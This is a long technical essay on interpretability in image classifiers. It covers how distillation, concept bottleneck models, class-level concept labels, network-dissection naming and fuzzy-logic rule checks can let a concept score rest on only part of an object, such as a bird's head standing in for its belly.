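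Distillation can teach a network features it may not learn from labels alone, even though it sees the same images and could already classify them all. The extra information is in the small scores an ensemble gives to other classes. If a car's headlight looks like a cat's eye, an ensemble that detects both the ears and the eyes of cats gives the car a small "cat" score, while a network that recognises cats only by their ears gives it none. Training on the label "car" doesn't penalise this difference. Distillation does, so the new network has to learn the eyes as well to match the ensemble's output.

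This theory is an appealing explanation of partial coverage because it doesn't require the parts to differ in strength, and it predicts good accuracy throughout. But no image in the model shows strong features of two classes at once, so the theory doesn't cover the bird with a grey back and a white belly. In this theory, a network that has learned only backs fails because the back is out of view, never because the belly is a different colour.

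### Cars, ensembles and a dispute

Allen-Zhu and Li offer heat maps as evidence that real networks behave this way. They trained ten ResNet-34 networks, a standard convolutional design, from different random initialisations and plotted which regions of some car images each network used. As the theory predicts, the maps highlighted different parts of the same cars for different networks. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that a network can rely on only some parts of a whole object. But there are only a few pictures, and a heat map is only indirect evidence of what a score depends on. Hiding the headlights and comparing how far the ten scores fell would have been a stronger test.

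They also report accuracies on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 categories. One ResNet-34 reached 71.66% on average, an ensemble of ten 76.85%, a network distilled from the ensemble 73.74% and a self-distilled network 73.14%. Training the sum of ten networks as one large model reached only 68.88%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. The four main results are in the order the theory predicts, but distillation helped less than predicted. The distilled network should have matched the ensemble, and self-distillation should have achieved half of the ensemble's improvement over a single network, but they achieved only 40% and 29% of it. Some of that improvement must come from something a single distilled network doesn't learn, at least with this training procedure.

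Another experiment trained new networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network, where each channel is one feature measured at every location. In one configuration, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8% for single networks but only from 80.3% to 78.8% for an ensemble. This is good evidence that the features are redundant, so many different subsets of them are enough for classification. But channels are not body parts, and the redundancy could be in colour or texture at one spot on the object.

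Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, dispute the theory's explanation of self-distillation. They argue that if each student learns its teacher's features and adds some of its own, accuracy should keep rising as each student becomes the next teacher. They tested two network designs on CIFAR-10, a ten-category benchmark, with and without heavy alteration of the training images and with three settings for the balance between labels and teacher outputs. Accuracy rose in the first round in 11 of the 12 combinations, but in all three rounds in only two. In a typical sequence, it went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then to 95.58% and 95.62%.

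This counts against the theory, but not decisively. Many of the changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and a network that is already 95% or 97% accurate has little room to improve. The procedures also differ. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the student learns its own features from the labels before it starts to match another network, whereas Pham and colleagues trained each student on labels and teacher outputs together. A student that quickly acquires its teacher's features may then get every image right and have little signal left for learning other features, which would be gradient starvation again.

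Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, meaning weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. On CIFAR-10, the first round produced flatter minima, and later rounds had no consistent further effect. But their results also contain counterexamples. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the first round raised accuracy from 95.23% to 95.94%, but the minimum was sharper by both of their measures. And on CIFAR-10, a training method designed to find flat minima reached a sharper minimum than the self-distilled ResNet18 but had higher accuracy, 96.25% against at most 95.84%.

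The two sides disagree about why self-distillation raises accuracy, but neither measured which parts of an object a network used before and after it. The claim that a single network may stop at a subset of useful features still stands, but there is less reason to expect repeated self-distillation to gradually add the missing parts.

### Are the missing features really missing?

As the linear-probe example showed, a network's features can encode the belly's colour even when the concept score does not depend on it. In that case, only the last layer would need to change.

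Chen and Sun (2023), in *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, provide evidence that something similar happens in object classifiers. A class activation map is a heat map that multiplies the features at each location by the last layer's weights for a class. For a cow, the standard map highlights mainly the head. Their alternative, LPCAM, leaves the trained classifier unchanged and finds the other parts in its features:

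1. It collects the features at all locations that the standard map marks at least faintly as "cow", across many images of cows.
2. It groups them into clusters, 12 for most of the experiments, which tend to correspond to parts such as the head, body and legs. It keeps the clusters whose average feature the classifier itself confidently assigns to "cow".
3. For a new image, it measures how similar each location is to each cluster and averages the resulting maps, so that a leg counts as much as a head.
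4. It subtracts a similar map for the surroundings, such as grass.

The new maps cover the cow's body and legs as well as its head. On PASCAL VOC, the benchmark of everyday objects from the pooling experiments, the masks covered 77.2% of object pixels, up from 65.2%. The share of marked pixels that belonged to an object barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%, so the gain did not come from simply marking more of the picture. On the larger COCO benchmark, coverage hardly changed, from 64.6% to 64.7%. Without the subtraction in the last step, coverage rose to 68.5%, which suggests that the method had trouble separating objects from their usual surroundings on COCO.

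Chen and Sun also give a bird example, in which they compared the ten largest of 2,048 features at the bird's head, the ten largest at its tail and the ten with the largest weights for "bird". Of the ten features with the largest weights, eight were among the largest at the head and two were among the largest at the tail. The features respond to the tail, but the class score relies on it much less than on the head.

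The last layer responds less to legs than to the head, but it must still respond to them to some extent, because the second step keeps a leg cluster only if the classifier would confidently call its average feature a cow. The standard map makes the difference between head and legs look larger because it scales every location relative to the strongest one, usually the head. The features at a leg may also partly reflect a nearby cow's head, since each location can draw on a wide area of the image.

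Chen and Sun also give a reason for the low weights that doesn't depend on a fading gradient. In one image of a bus, the map for "bus" left out the upper and front parts, and the maps for "car" and "train" highlighted exactly those parts. Parts that several categories share can count as evidence for the wrong category, so training may keep their weights low however long it lasts. A concept can have the same problem. If many birds that are not grey overall have grey bellies, a grey belly is weak evidence for "grey bird", and a low weight on it is partly justified.

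Most of these results come from convolutional networks, and none of the proofs covers vision transformers. Chen and Sun did apply LPCAM to one transformer-based method, and the overlap between its initial masks and the true ones rose from 61.7% to 63.5%. For a common method based on a convolutional network, the overlap rose from 48.8% to 54.9%. This suggests that the transformer's maps were also incomplete, though they started out better and had less room to improve. The methods differ in more than their backbones, so this comparison is weak evidence about transformers in general. Rossetti and colleagues trained a transformer on image labels alone, and its masks covered much of each object, so training does not always stop at a few parts.

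In the lazy aggregation described in the 2026 work on vision transformers, a summary vector draws on background patches, so sky or water can help the model give the right answer. The gradient calculation shows that any cue that raises the margin reduces the training signal for every other cue. A background that usually accompanies grey birds could therefore leave too little signal for the model to learn the belly, just as the back does.

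## How concept labels make one part stand in for another

Unlike the labels in the examples so far, CUB's usual labels often don't describe the bird in the photograph. Every image of a species has the same 112 concept labels, so a photograph that shows only a bird's head may still have the label "grey belly". A detector can predict that label correctly only by using cues to the species, many of which are on the head.

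### One set of labels per species

In the majority vote by Koh and colleagues, for example, every crow gets the label "black wings" if most of the crows in the data have them. Let $C_{yj}$ be 1 if species $y$ has concept $j$ after the vote and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose that a detector has access to only some of the evidence in an image, $e$, such as the appearance of the head. The prediction with the lowest expected logistic loss is the probability of a positive label given that evidence:

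$$P(c_j = 1 \mid e) = \sum_y P(y \mid e)\, C_{yj}.$$

If the bird's head identifies the species with certainty, only one term of the sum remains and the prediction equals the label for all 112 concepts, including those about the tail. Even if the head only narrows the choice to three species, the prediction for "grey belly" is certain when all three have grey bellies. Saralajew and colleagues describe the extreme case as a lookup table, in which a model recognises the species, reads off its 112 labels and reaches 100% concept accuracy without using any evidence for the concepts.

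A detector that relies on the belly does worse than one that relies on the head. Suppose the belly is out of view or has an unusual colour in 15% of the photographs of grey-bellied species, while the head leaves the label uncertain in only 5%. The belly detector then makes at least three times as many mistakes on these birds. When it makes a mistake on a training photograph labelled "grey belly" because the belly is hidden, training pushes it to use any other feature that predicts the label, just as training on mixed birds pushed the two-weight detector to use the belly.

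Instance-level labels weaken this incentive but don't remove it. If workers marked "grey belly" in 80% of the photographs of a species, the best prediction from the head alone is 0.8. Using the belly when it is visible can improve on that, so training rewards the detector for learning it, but the head still predicts the label well.

### How often labels and photographs disagree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for every image and concept and found that they matched in about 82% of cases. The CUB workers had rated their certainty on a four-point scale. Keeping only the most certain labels, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreements. Saralajew and colleagues name three causes: parts that are out of view, individual birds that differ from most of their species, and workers' mistakes. In 64–65%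 of the disagreements, the majority vote removed a concept that the worker had marked as present, and in the rest it added one that the worker had not marked.

An agreement of 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of CUB in which about 20% of the concept labels are positive, so a detector that always answered "absent" would match about 80% of them. If the class-level labels have the same share of positives, a rough calculation suggests that about 6% of all cases are positive labels that the worker didn't confirm, which is nearly a third of the positive labels. Another 12% are concepts that a worker marked as present and the vote removed, which is nearly half of everything the workers marked as present.

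Koh and colleagues' models, by contrast, matched about 97% of the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector that relied on the evidence in each image would match only about 82%, so a figure far above that must come from cues to the species. The argument is broadly right, but 82% is not an exact ceiling because workers sometimes made mistakes. One marked body and tail concepts in a photograph that shows only the bird's head. If a worker misjudged a visible part and the majority vote is correct, a detector that classified the part correctly would match the vote. The ceiling for a well-grounded detector is therefore probably somewhat higher than 82%, though workers would have to have made a great many mistakes for it to reach 97%.

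Koh and colleagues treated low concept error as a sign that the scores matched the true concepts. They noted in a footnote that a model that had learned spurious correlations could still have low error if the validation set was skewed. Class-level labels produce that kind of skew, because a model can use the same species cues to predict both the training and test labels.

### How well true concepts identify the species

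How accurate would a classifier be if it had only the concepts to go on? Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the workers' instance-level labels, with no access to the images. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds correctly, where guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%. A linear model and a set of decision trees did slightly worse, so a lack of flexibility in the classifier is unlikely to explain the result. (The class-level labels would have made the exercise pointless, since each species has its own combination and a lookup would be perfect.)

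Common CBMs and CEMs reach 70% or more. Some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate, because the workers' labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label doesn't record how grey a belly is or how long a bill is. The audit therefore treats 37.5% as the centre of a loose reference band.

The CEM's concept scores look much like what it would produce by identifying the species and looking up its labels. After thresholding, the 112 predicted concepts differed from the nearest species' label set in fewer than four places on average, and that species was the correct one for 70.5% of the images. Scores based on the parts visible in each photograph should match the species labels less closely, because some parts are hidden and individuals vary.

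Training on instance-level labels didn't fully remove the species information. The joint CBM's scores then predicted species with 57.2% accuracy, or 52.1% after thresholding, still well above 37.5%. These models also matched the class-level labels (84.1%) more often than the instance-level labels they were trained on (80.0%). This is probably partly because the network averaged out the workers' mistakes and partly because it still relied on the species.

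### Restricting the evidence to small patches

Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect the features at one location, to find out how species information enters the concept scores. They trained each model on class-level concept labels without a separate loss for the species, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from its 112 concept scores. The probe's accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain.

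| Receptive field | Match with class-level concept labels | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet50's scores evidently depended on more than a small patch. But the fall from 72% to 16% reflects the loss of legitimate evidence as well as illegitimate information, because small patches also cut off features such as the shape of a bill. Backbones can also differ in more than their receptive fields, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim an exact causal breakdown.

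The 33-pixel model's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true concepts supported, but its scores might contain a similar amount of the wrong information rather than only the right information. The localisation results below suggest that this is closer to the truth.

Adding a species loss to the 33-pixel model made the problem worse. The probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while the match with the concept labels fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The species loss directly favored concept scores that carried information the concept labels didn't support.

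A separate experiment on a standard CBM points to another route. There each concept score is a product of three factors,

$$s_i = \|w_i\|\,\|g(x)\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $g(x)$ is the feature vector that all concepts share, $w_i$ is the weight vector for concept $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the features match that particular concept. Yet the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and images with longer feature vectors tended to have more concepts at their extreme values (a correlation of 0.575). A distinctive head that lengthened the shared vector could therefore raise the scores for belly and tail concepts as well. Fixing both lengths removed the effect, but it also cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The patch experiments avoided the problem by using only the angle and giving each concept its own feature vector.

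### Where the concept scores peak

In the 33-pixel model, each concept score is the maximum over locations, so the patch that produced it is known exactly. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch's centre lay near the CUB keypoint for the part that the concept names. They measured how often the two were within about 34 pixels of each other, in images 224 pixels wide. They ran the test on two copies of the model, one for each kind of label.

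| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All cases | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The architecture was the same in both columns, so the labels account for the difference. Head concepts peaked in the right place 4.4 times as often as body concepts with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times as often with instance-level labels. The overall gain is small because instance-level labels also made head concepts less accurate. Part of the 0.80 that head concepts scored with class-level labels presumably came from a general tendency to peak on the head, which is correct when the concept is about the head.

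Tails and legs scored badly with either kind of label. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a peak at a random location would score roughly the same as the 0.08 for tails. These parts are small, often hidden and near the edge of the bird, and the model's grid of locations is coarse.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the peak was closer to the correct part. The model with class-level labels scored 0.519 and the one with instance-level labels scored 0.569, where chance is 0.5. So even with the better labels, the model was only slightly better than chance at telling apart two parts with the same description.

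All these figures cover only cases in which the concept was present, the worker was fairly certain, the part was visible and the model had detected the concept, so they don't measure false detections. A missed keypoint also doesn't show where the peak was. The evidence that the peak was often on the head comes partly from the highest-scoring patches. With class-level labels, these patches often showed heads even for concepts unrelated to the head.

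### What happens when the named part is blurred

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. As controls, they blurred unrelated parts and random areas. They tested the 33-pixel model and a CEM, both trained on class-level labels. The fourth and fifth columns below were calculated by subtraction from the differences they report.

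| Model | Range of scores | Fall: named part | Fall: unrelated part | Fall: random area | Changed class predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-pixel model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which blurring the named part changed the predicted species. For the CEM, blurring the belly might change the predicted species but barely change the "grey belly" score, because the class predictor uses the CEM's concept vectors, which can change more than the scores do. Someone who looked only at the scores would not see why the prediction changed.

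The fall of 0.034 may understate the effect on the CEM because its scores are probabilities. The drop from 0.999 to 0.965 cuts the raw output before the sigmoid from about 6.9 to 3.3. The comparison with unrelated parts is more informative. Blurring an unrelated part lowered the score almost as much as blurring the named part, so very little of the response was specific to the named part. This doesn't show that the CEM relied on the head instead, because its backbone covers the whole image and its scores could draw on many redundant cues across the bird.

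The 33-pixel model responded much more strongly, but mostly to blurring on the head. Blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 on the head and by 0.135 elsewhere. Since the model can use only one patch at a time, another patch must usually have been able to support the body and tail scores when the named part was blurred. Together with the localisation results, this is strong evidence that part substitution occurred and that scores with names like "grey belly" depended on some part other than the belly, often the head.

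Saralajew and colleagues limit their conclusions to CUB with its 112 processed concepts. The CBM and CEM used a different backbone from the patch models and photographs that were not cropped around the bird, so the two rows of the table above are not directly comparable. They also did not test what happens when a person corrects a concept score. They argue that ungrounded scores undermine such corrections, because a person who changes the score after looking at the belly changes a number that the class predictor uses as evidence from the head.

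### What follows for concepts about the whole bird

The audit doesn't show that a whole-object concept rests on only some of the object's parts, because the part tests left out primary colour. The model might base its score for "primary colour is grey" on the whole bird, the back or only the bill.

The mechanism does apply to primary colour, though. Primary colour has a class-level label like any other concept, and the sum over species treats "grey belly" and "grey bird" the same way, so a head that identifies the species is enough for both. If the primary-colour score depended only on the head, it would count as partial coverage, since the head is one of the relevant parts. But it would be an odd kind of partial coverage if the score responded to the shape of the bill and not to anything grey, because repainting the head would then leave the score unchanged.

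There is also reason to expect less trouble with primary colour than with tails. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two kinds of label agreed much better for consistently visible attributes, such as overall colour and size, than for fine shapes and tail attributes. A detector that measured the bird's colour would therefore disagree with the class-level labels less often, and training would be less likely to shift it to the head. The audit doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

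Better labels can't fully solve the problem for concepts that name the whole object. If each image is accurately labelled for "grey belly", a detector that relies on the head fails whenever the belly is atypical. But a detector that relies on the back to predict "grey bird" fails on accurate labels only when the bird has mixed colours, which may be rare.

### Labels from vision-language models

Most datasets have no concept labels, and collecting them by hand is expensive. Many newer CBMs get them from a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text. In a 2025 study, Debole and colleagues compared labels from three such models with human labels on CUB, CelebA (portraits of celebrities) and Shapes3d (computer-generated objects). The models were CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase; Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes;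 and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. Each cell gives precision (the share of the model's positive labels that were correct), then recall (the share of true concepts that it found).

| Model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

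Surprisingly, the models did best on bird anatomy and worst on coloured blocks. Debole and colleagues suggest that synthetic images are too unlike the models' training data. Their procedure may be another reason, because they named the image's class to LLaVA before asking whether the concept was present. On CUB, a model that knows bird species could answer from the name without using the photograph, and its answers would agree well with class-level labels. High precision on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the model found the belly and judged its colour.

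The agreement looks worse without the species name. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to label 293 CUB attributes in 25 images each and compared its answers with the workers' instance-level labels. When the photographs were shown in grids of 25, GPT-4.1 matched 65.9% of the labels given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when it also had 25 example images of the attribute. The match rose to 74.0% with one photograph at a time, but labelling ImageNet that way would have cost $9,250 instead of $370. The workers' mistakes limit how high these figures could go, and newer models may do better.

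De Santis and colleagues also show that class information can replace the concept. VLG-CBM, which takes its labels from Grounding DINO, normally searches for each concept only in images of the classes to which a language model has assigned it. The team kept these assignments but replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". In their examples, the model still identified the species correctly from one or two of these meaningless concepts. If Grounding DINO sometimes detects "bird pizza" in photographs of one species, and VLG-CBM doesn't search for it in any other, the label is a noisy label for that species. This is another case of the lookup problem, except that the named part doesn't exist.

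Poor concept labels need not reduce class accuracy, which makes them easy to overlook. On CUB, the follow-up by Debole and colleagues gives a standard CBM an F1 score of 0.69 for species and 0.86 for concepts. LF-CBM, which learns from CLIP's similarity scores, got 0.67 for species but only 0.48 for concepts. (The 2025 study reports the same pattern with a different measure, the area under the ROC curve. Some of its values, such as 0.25, would be far worse than guessing, and the follow-up gives much higher ones for the same methods, so the later figures seem safer.)

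The follow-up proposes adding a few human labels. With labels for 340 training images, or 7% of the set, and features from the vision model DINO, its method reached a concept F1 of 0.89, higher than the CBM that had all the labels. That is impressive for so few labels, but it doesn't show that the concept scores are based on the right parts. The 340 images amount to fewer than two per species. If their labels were the usual class-level ones, a model whose features separate the species well could learn each species' label set from those few examples. The method's species F1 of 0.88 suggests that DINO's features separate them well.

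## When an explanation or rule names the whole on evidence from a part

The explanation "classified as a gull because it is grey" contains three claims: the bird in the photograph is grey, the model detected grey on all the parts of the bird that matter for the concept, and this detection raised the score for "gull". If the concept score rests on only some of those parts, the second claim is false, but the other two can still be true.

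Suppose a concept bottleneck model multiplies the "grey bird" score by 2 when it adds up the evidence for "gull". If the score is 0.9, the concept contributes 1.8, and setting the score to zero removes exactly 1.8. This settles the claim about the prediction, whichever part of the bird produced the 0.9. The four cases below take "grey" to mean that every visible part is grey:

| Bird and model | Bird is grey | Detected across the bird | Raised the gull score |
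|---|---|---|---|
| Grey all over; score uses every part | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey all over; score uses only the back | yes | no | yes |
| Grey back, white belly; score uses only the back | no | no | yes |
| Grey all over; score uses every part, but has no weight for "gull" | yes | yes | no |

The first three cases produce the same explanation. A list of weighted concepts describes the last column exactly, but readers may wrongly assume it describes the middle column just as exactly.

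A typical gull has a grey back and wings but a white head, belly and tail, so it is grey only under the "some part" reading. A detector that responds only to backs would still be very useful for recognising gulls. "Because its back is grey" would be a correct explanation, so the fault is in the concept's name as much as in the detector.

### How an internal unit gets its name

In a concept bottleneck model, the names come from the training labels. In an ordinary classifier, researchers have to find names afterwards for its internal units, or filters, each of which measures one feature at every location. The usual procedure is:

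1. Run the network on many images and find where the unit responds most strongly.
2. Enlarge the unit's coarse response map to the size of the image and mark the region above a threshold.
3. Compare this active region with outlines that people have drawn around objects, parts and materials.
4. Give the unit the name of the outline that matches best.
5. Replace the unit's number with that name in an explanation or rule.

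Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made the matching systematic in *Network Dissection*. They marked the top 0.5% of each unit's responses and measured the overlap with each labelled concept as the shared area divided by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04.

A part detector can acquire the whole object's name at the matching step. Take a unit that responds only to birds' heads, and let the head fill a fraction $h$ of the bird. Suppose the active region contains the whole head, stays inside the bird and covers a fraction $a$ of it. The two overlaps are then

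$$\text{overlap with "head"} = \frac{h}{a}, \qquad \text{overlap with "bird"} = a,$$

so "bird" wins whenever $a > \sqrt{h}$. If the head is 15% of the bird, the crossover is at about 39%. An active region that fits the head exactly scores 1 for "head" and 0.15 for "bird". One that spreads over half the bird scores 0.30 for "head" and 0.50 for "bird", and the unit becomes a "bird detector" although only heads activate it. Such spreading is a real risk because the response maps of late layers have few cells.

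A limited vocabulary has the same effect. If nobody has outlined heads in the dataset, "bird" may be the only candidate, and even a unit that matches the head exactly overlaps "bird" by 0.15, nearly four times the threshold. The low overlap suggests that the unit may cover only part of the bird, but that information is lost when a rule uses the name without the number.

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) extended the procedure to rules. They converted the last convolutional layer's filter outputs into on-or-off values and learned a logic program that predicts the class from them. They then replaced the filter numbers with names, which they found by comparing labelled outlines with the images that activate each filter most strongly. Because the names are added after the rules are learned, they don't affect the predictions. If the learned rule is "gull if filter 137 is on and filter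 52 is off", it predicts the same class whether filter 137 is called "grey bird" or "grey back". A rule's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its names are right. The nonsense concept "bird pizza" in De Santis and colleagues' experiment also shows that a signal can be useful without having a meaningful name.

### Filters and clusters in older networks

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied how many filters deserve a name in AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. For each of the 256 filters in its fifth layer and each of 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten images of that class with the strongest responses and judged whether the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven of them.

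For each class, an average of about 7% of the filters, or 18, matched a semantic part, meaning one people can name, such as a wheel. Another 3% matched backgrounds such as grass, and 10% matched something else, usually a colour or texture but sometimes a fragment of a part or a group of parts. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify.

Looking only at a filter's ten strongest images makes it seem more consistent than it is, so a name that fits those images can be wrong for many of the filter's other responses. By human judgement, 59 of the 105 parts annotated in the dataset had a matching filter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the filters as part detectors on all images of each class, and only 34 parts passed. They had made this test easy by fitting each detection to the part's outline, searching for the best combination of filters and using images on which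 the network had trained. For 71 parts, the chosen combination found more than half of the instances, but it often fired elsewhere too.

The choice of images can also determine what a filter is called. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so anyone who inspected only the cars would call it a wheel detector.

Rules tend to use the filters that matter most for a class, and those are easier to name. To find them, the team switched off each filter and measured how far the class score fell. Only about nine filters per class had a clear effect. Switching off all these influential filters together lowered the average class score, which was 69.2, by 48.6, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8. About 40% of the influential filters matched a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. This is encouraging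 for rule extraction, but more than half of the influential filters still have no part name.

The same work included an early test of which parts a class score depends on. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out one part at a time and recorded the fall in the score for the object's class. For bicycles, only the wheel had a clear effect. The head mattered most for cats, and the torso mattered a great deal for horses and cows. They suggest that this difference partly reflects the photographs, since pictures of pets are often close-ups that hide the body, while pictures of horses usually show the whole animal.

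This resembles partial coverage, with "bicycle" or "cat" as the claim about the whole object. But removing larger parts also produced larger falls (a correlation of 0.87), as one would expect, since it removes more of the picture. The black shape also preserved the part's outline, so the network still had some information about the part. Because the test removed one part at a time, two parts that could each substitute for the other might both have looked unimportant.

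It may be better to name patterns of activity across many filters than to name single filters. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) clustered the patterns of activity across all the filters in one layer of VGG-16, another older network. They did this separately for six kinds of vehicle and merged similar clusters, which left between 176 and 257 for each kind. On cars, with 35 kinds of labelled part, the best cluster for each part reached an average precision of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the best single filter. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over different thresholds.

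Clusters are better detectors, but they don't always correspond to one part. Most matched one to three parts, and some matched four. The parts that shared a cluster often looked alike, like a car's side and front windows. Other clusters matched the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. The number of parts per cluster is probably a little too high, because Wang and colleagues matched each cluster to the set of parts that suited it best, and a detection is more likely to count as correct when the set is larger.

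Several clusters can also respond to different areas of one part. In a follow-up, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) combined the votes of several clusters to detect each part. They report that when other objects covered much of the vehicle, this method detected parts better than networks trained specifically to find them. If a part is spread over many clusters, naming one cluster after the whole part overstates what that cluster covers.

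These figures come from AlexNet and VGG-16, which are long out of date, and neither 7% nor "one to three parts" may hold in a current network. But the basic mismatch still appeared in the 2026 CUB audit, where the highest-scoring patches for concepts unrelated to the head often showed heads.

### How a rule check can pass

Once a concept has a name, people can check the model against rules that use it, such as "if the bird is a gull, it is grey". In fuzzy logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), which suits the graded outputs of a network. Suppose the five parts of a bird have truth values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for "grey". The truth value of "some part is grey" is the maximum, 0.9, and that of "every part is grey" is the minimum, 0.1. Some systems instead use the mean for "every", which gives 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the bird counts as grey under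 both the maximum and the mean, although two of its parts are hardly grey.

Other definitions of "every" are even stricter. Multiplying the five values gives about 0.013. Another standard definition adds them and subtracts 4, which gives 0 here because negative results count as 0. Only the mean lets strong parts make up for weak ones, as it does in pooling.

Which reading is lenient also depends on the side of the rule where the concept appears. One common formula for "if $a$, then $b$" is $1 - a + ab$. The table applies it to a bird that the model firmly classifies as a gull, and then to one that it firmly classifies as something else:

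| Reading of "grey" | Truth value | "If gull, then grey", for a gull | "If grey, then gull", for a non-gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some part | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Every part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the strict reading passes because the bird isn't grey enough for the rule to apply, and a rule whose condition fails counts as satisfied. Choosing "every part" throughout is therefore no safeguard. The calculation also needs a separate truth value for each part, which a model that supplies only one pooled score of 0.9 doesn't provide.

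Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, applied such checks to two real networks, both object detectors that draw boxes around people and other objects. They tested the detectors against the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Without changing the detectors, they attached small models to the internal features to mark eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. They then gave each pixel a truth value for "if there is a body part here, there is a person here".

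The experiments computed "some" as the maximum and "every" as the mean over pixels, not over body parts. Mean agreement with the rule was between 0.975 and 0.994 for both detectors, whichever version of fuzzy logic the team used. Yet 27.7% of the test images counted as faulty, meaning that a person the detector had missed filled at least half of a 33-pixel-wide window somewhere in the image. Mean agreement can stay high despite these misses because a patch of sky contains no body part and so satisfies the rule automatically, and a large photograph can contain enough sky to outweigh a missed person.

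To raise alarms, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the violations within a small window and used the worst window in the image instead of this mean, so that sky elsewhere couldn't dilute the violations from a missed person. For the smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, one threshold caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct.

The rules weren't designed to test whether "person" rests on the whole person. A second rule, "a person should have a body part", requires only that some marked part appear in the detected area, so a single wrist is enough. That makes sense for catching boxes that contain no person, because people in photographs are often partly hidden. But a detector that relied entirely on faces would pass whenever the part models marked an eye. The part models were also rough. At the standard threshold, the overlap between predicted and true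 parts ranged from about 0.06 for ankles to 0.42 for eyes.

Inspecting the worst violations by hand revealed more about parts. EfficientDet sometimes missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. This suggests that its "person" score depended heavily on the face, although a few examples can't show how often that happened.

### When the rule is partial and the concept may not be

A rule can also describe too little of what a network has learned. In *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) generated rules for a network that recognised towers of coloured blocks. A tower had a blue block at the bottom, with a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy on validation images.

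The LIME-Aleph method combines two existing tools. LIME hides patches of an image at random and fits a simple weighted model to estimate which patches matter most for the class. LIME-Aleph keeps the top few patches, notes their colours and positions, and swaps pairs of these patches. The network classifies each altered image, which supplies new positive and negative examples. Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then looks for a rule that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

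With three patches, the rule said in effect that the cyan block must stand on another block. With four, it said that a cyan block must be above a blue one. Three differently coloured blocks can form six columns, and only two of these are towers:

| Column, bottom to top | Tower | Cyan on another block | Cyan above blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, cyan, green | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue, green, cyan | yes | yes | yes |
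| Green, blue, cyan | no | yes | yes |
| Green, cyan, blue | no | yes | no |
| Cyan, blue, green | no | no | no |
| Cyan, green, blue | no | no | no |

Each rule accepts both towers, but the first also accepts two false towers and the second accepts one. Combining the rules wouldn't help, because any column that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. Rabold and colleagues describe the rules as partial and too general.

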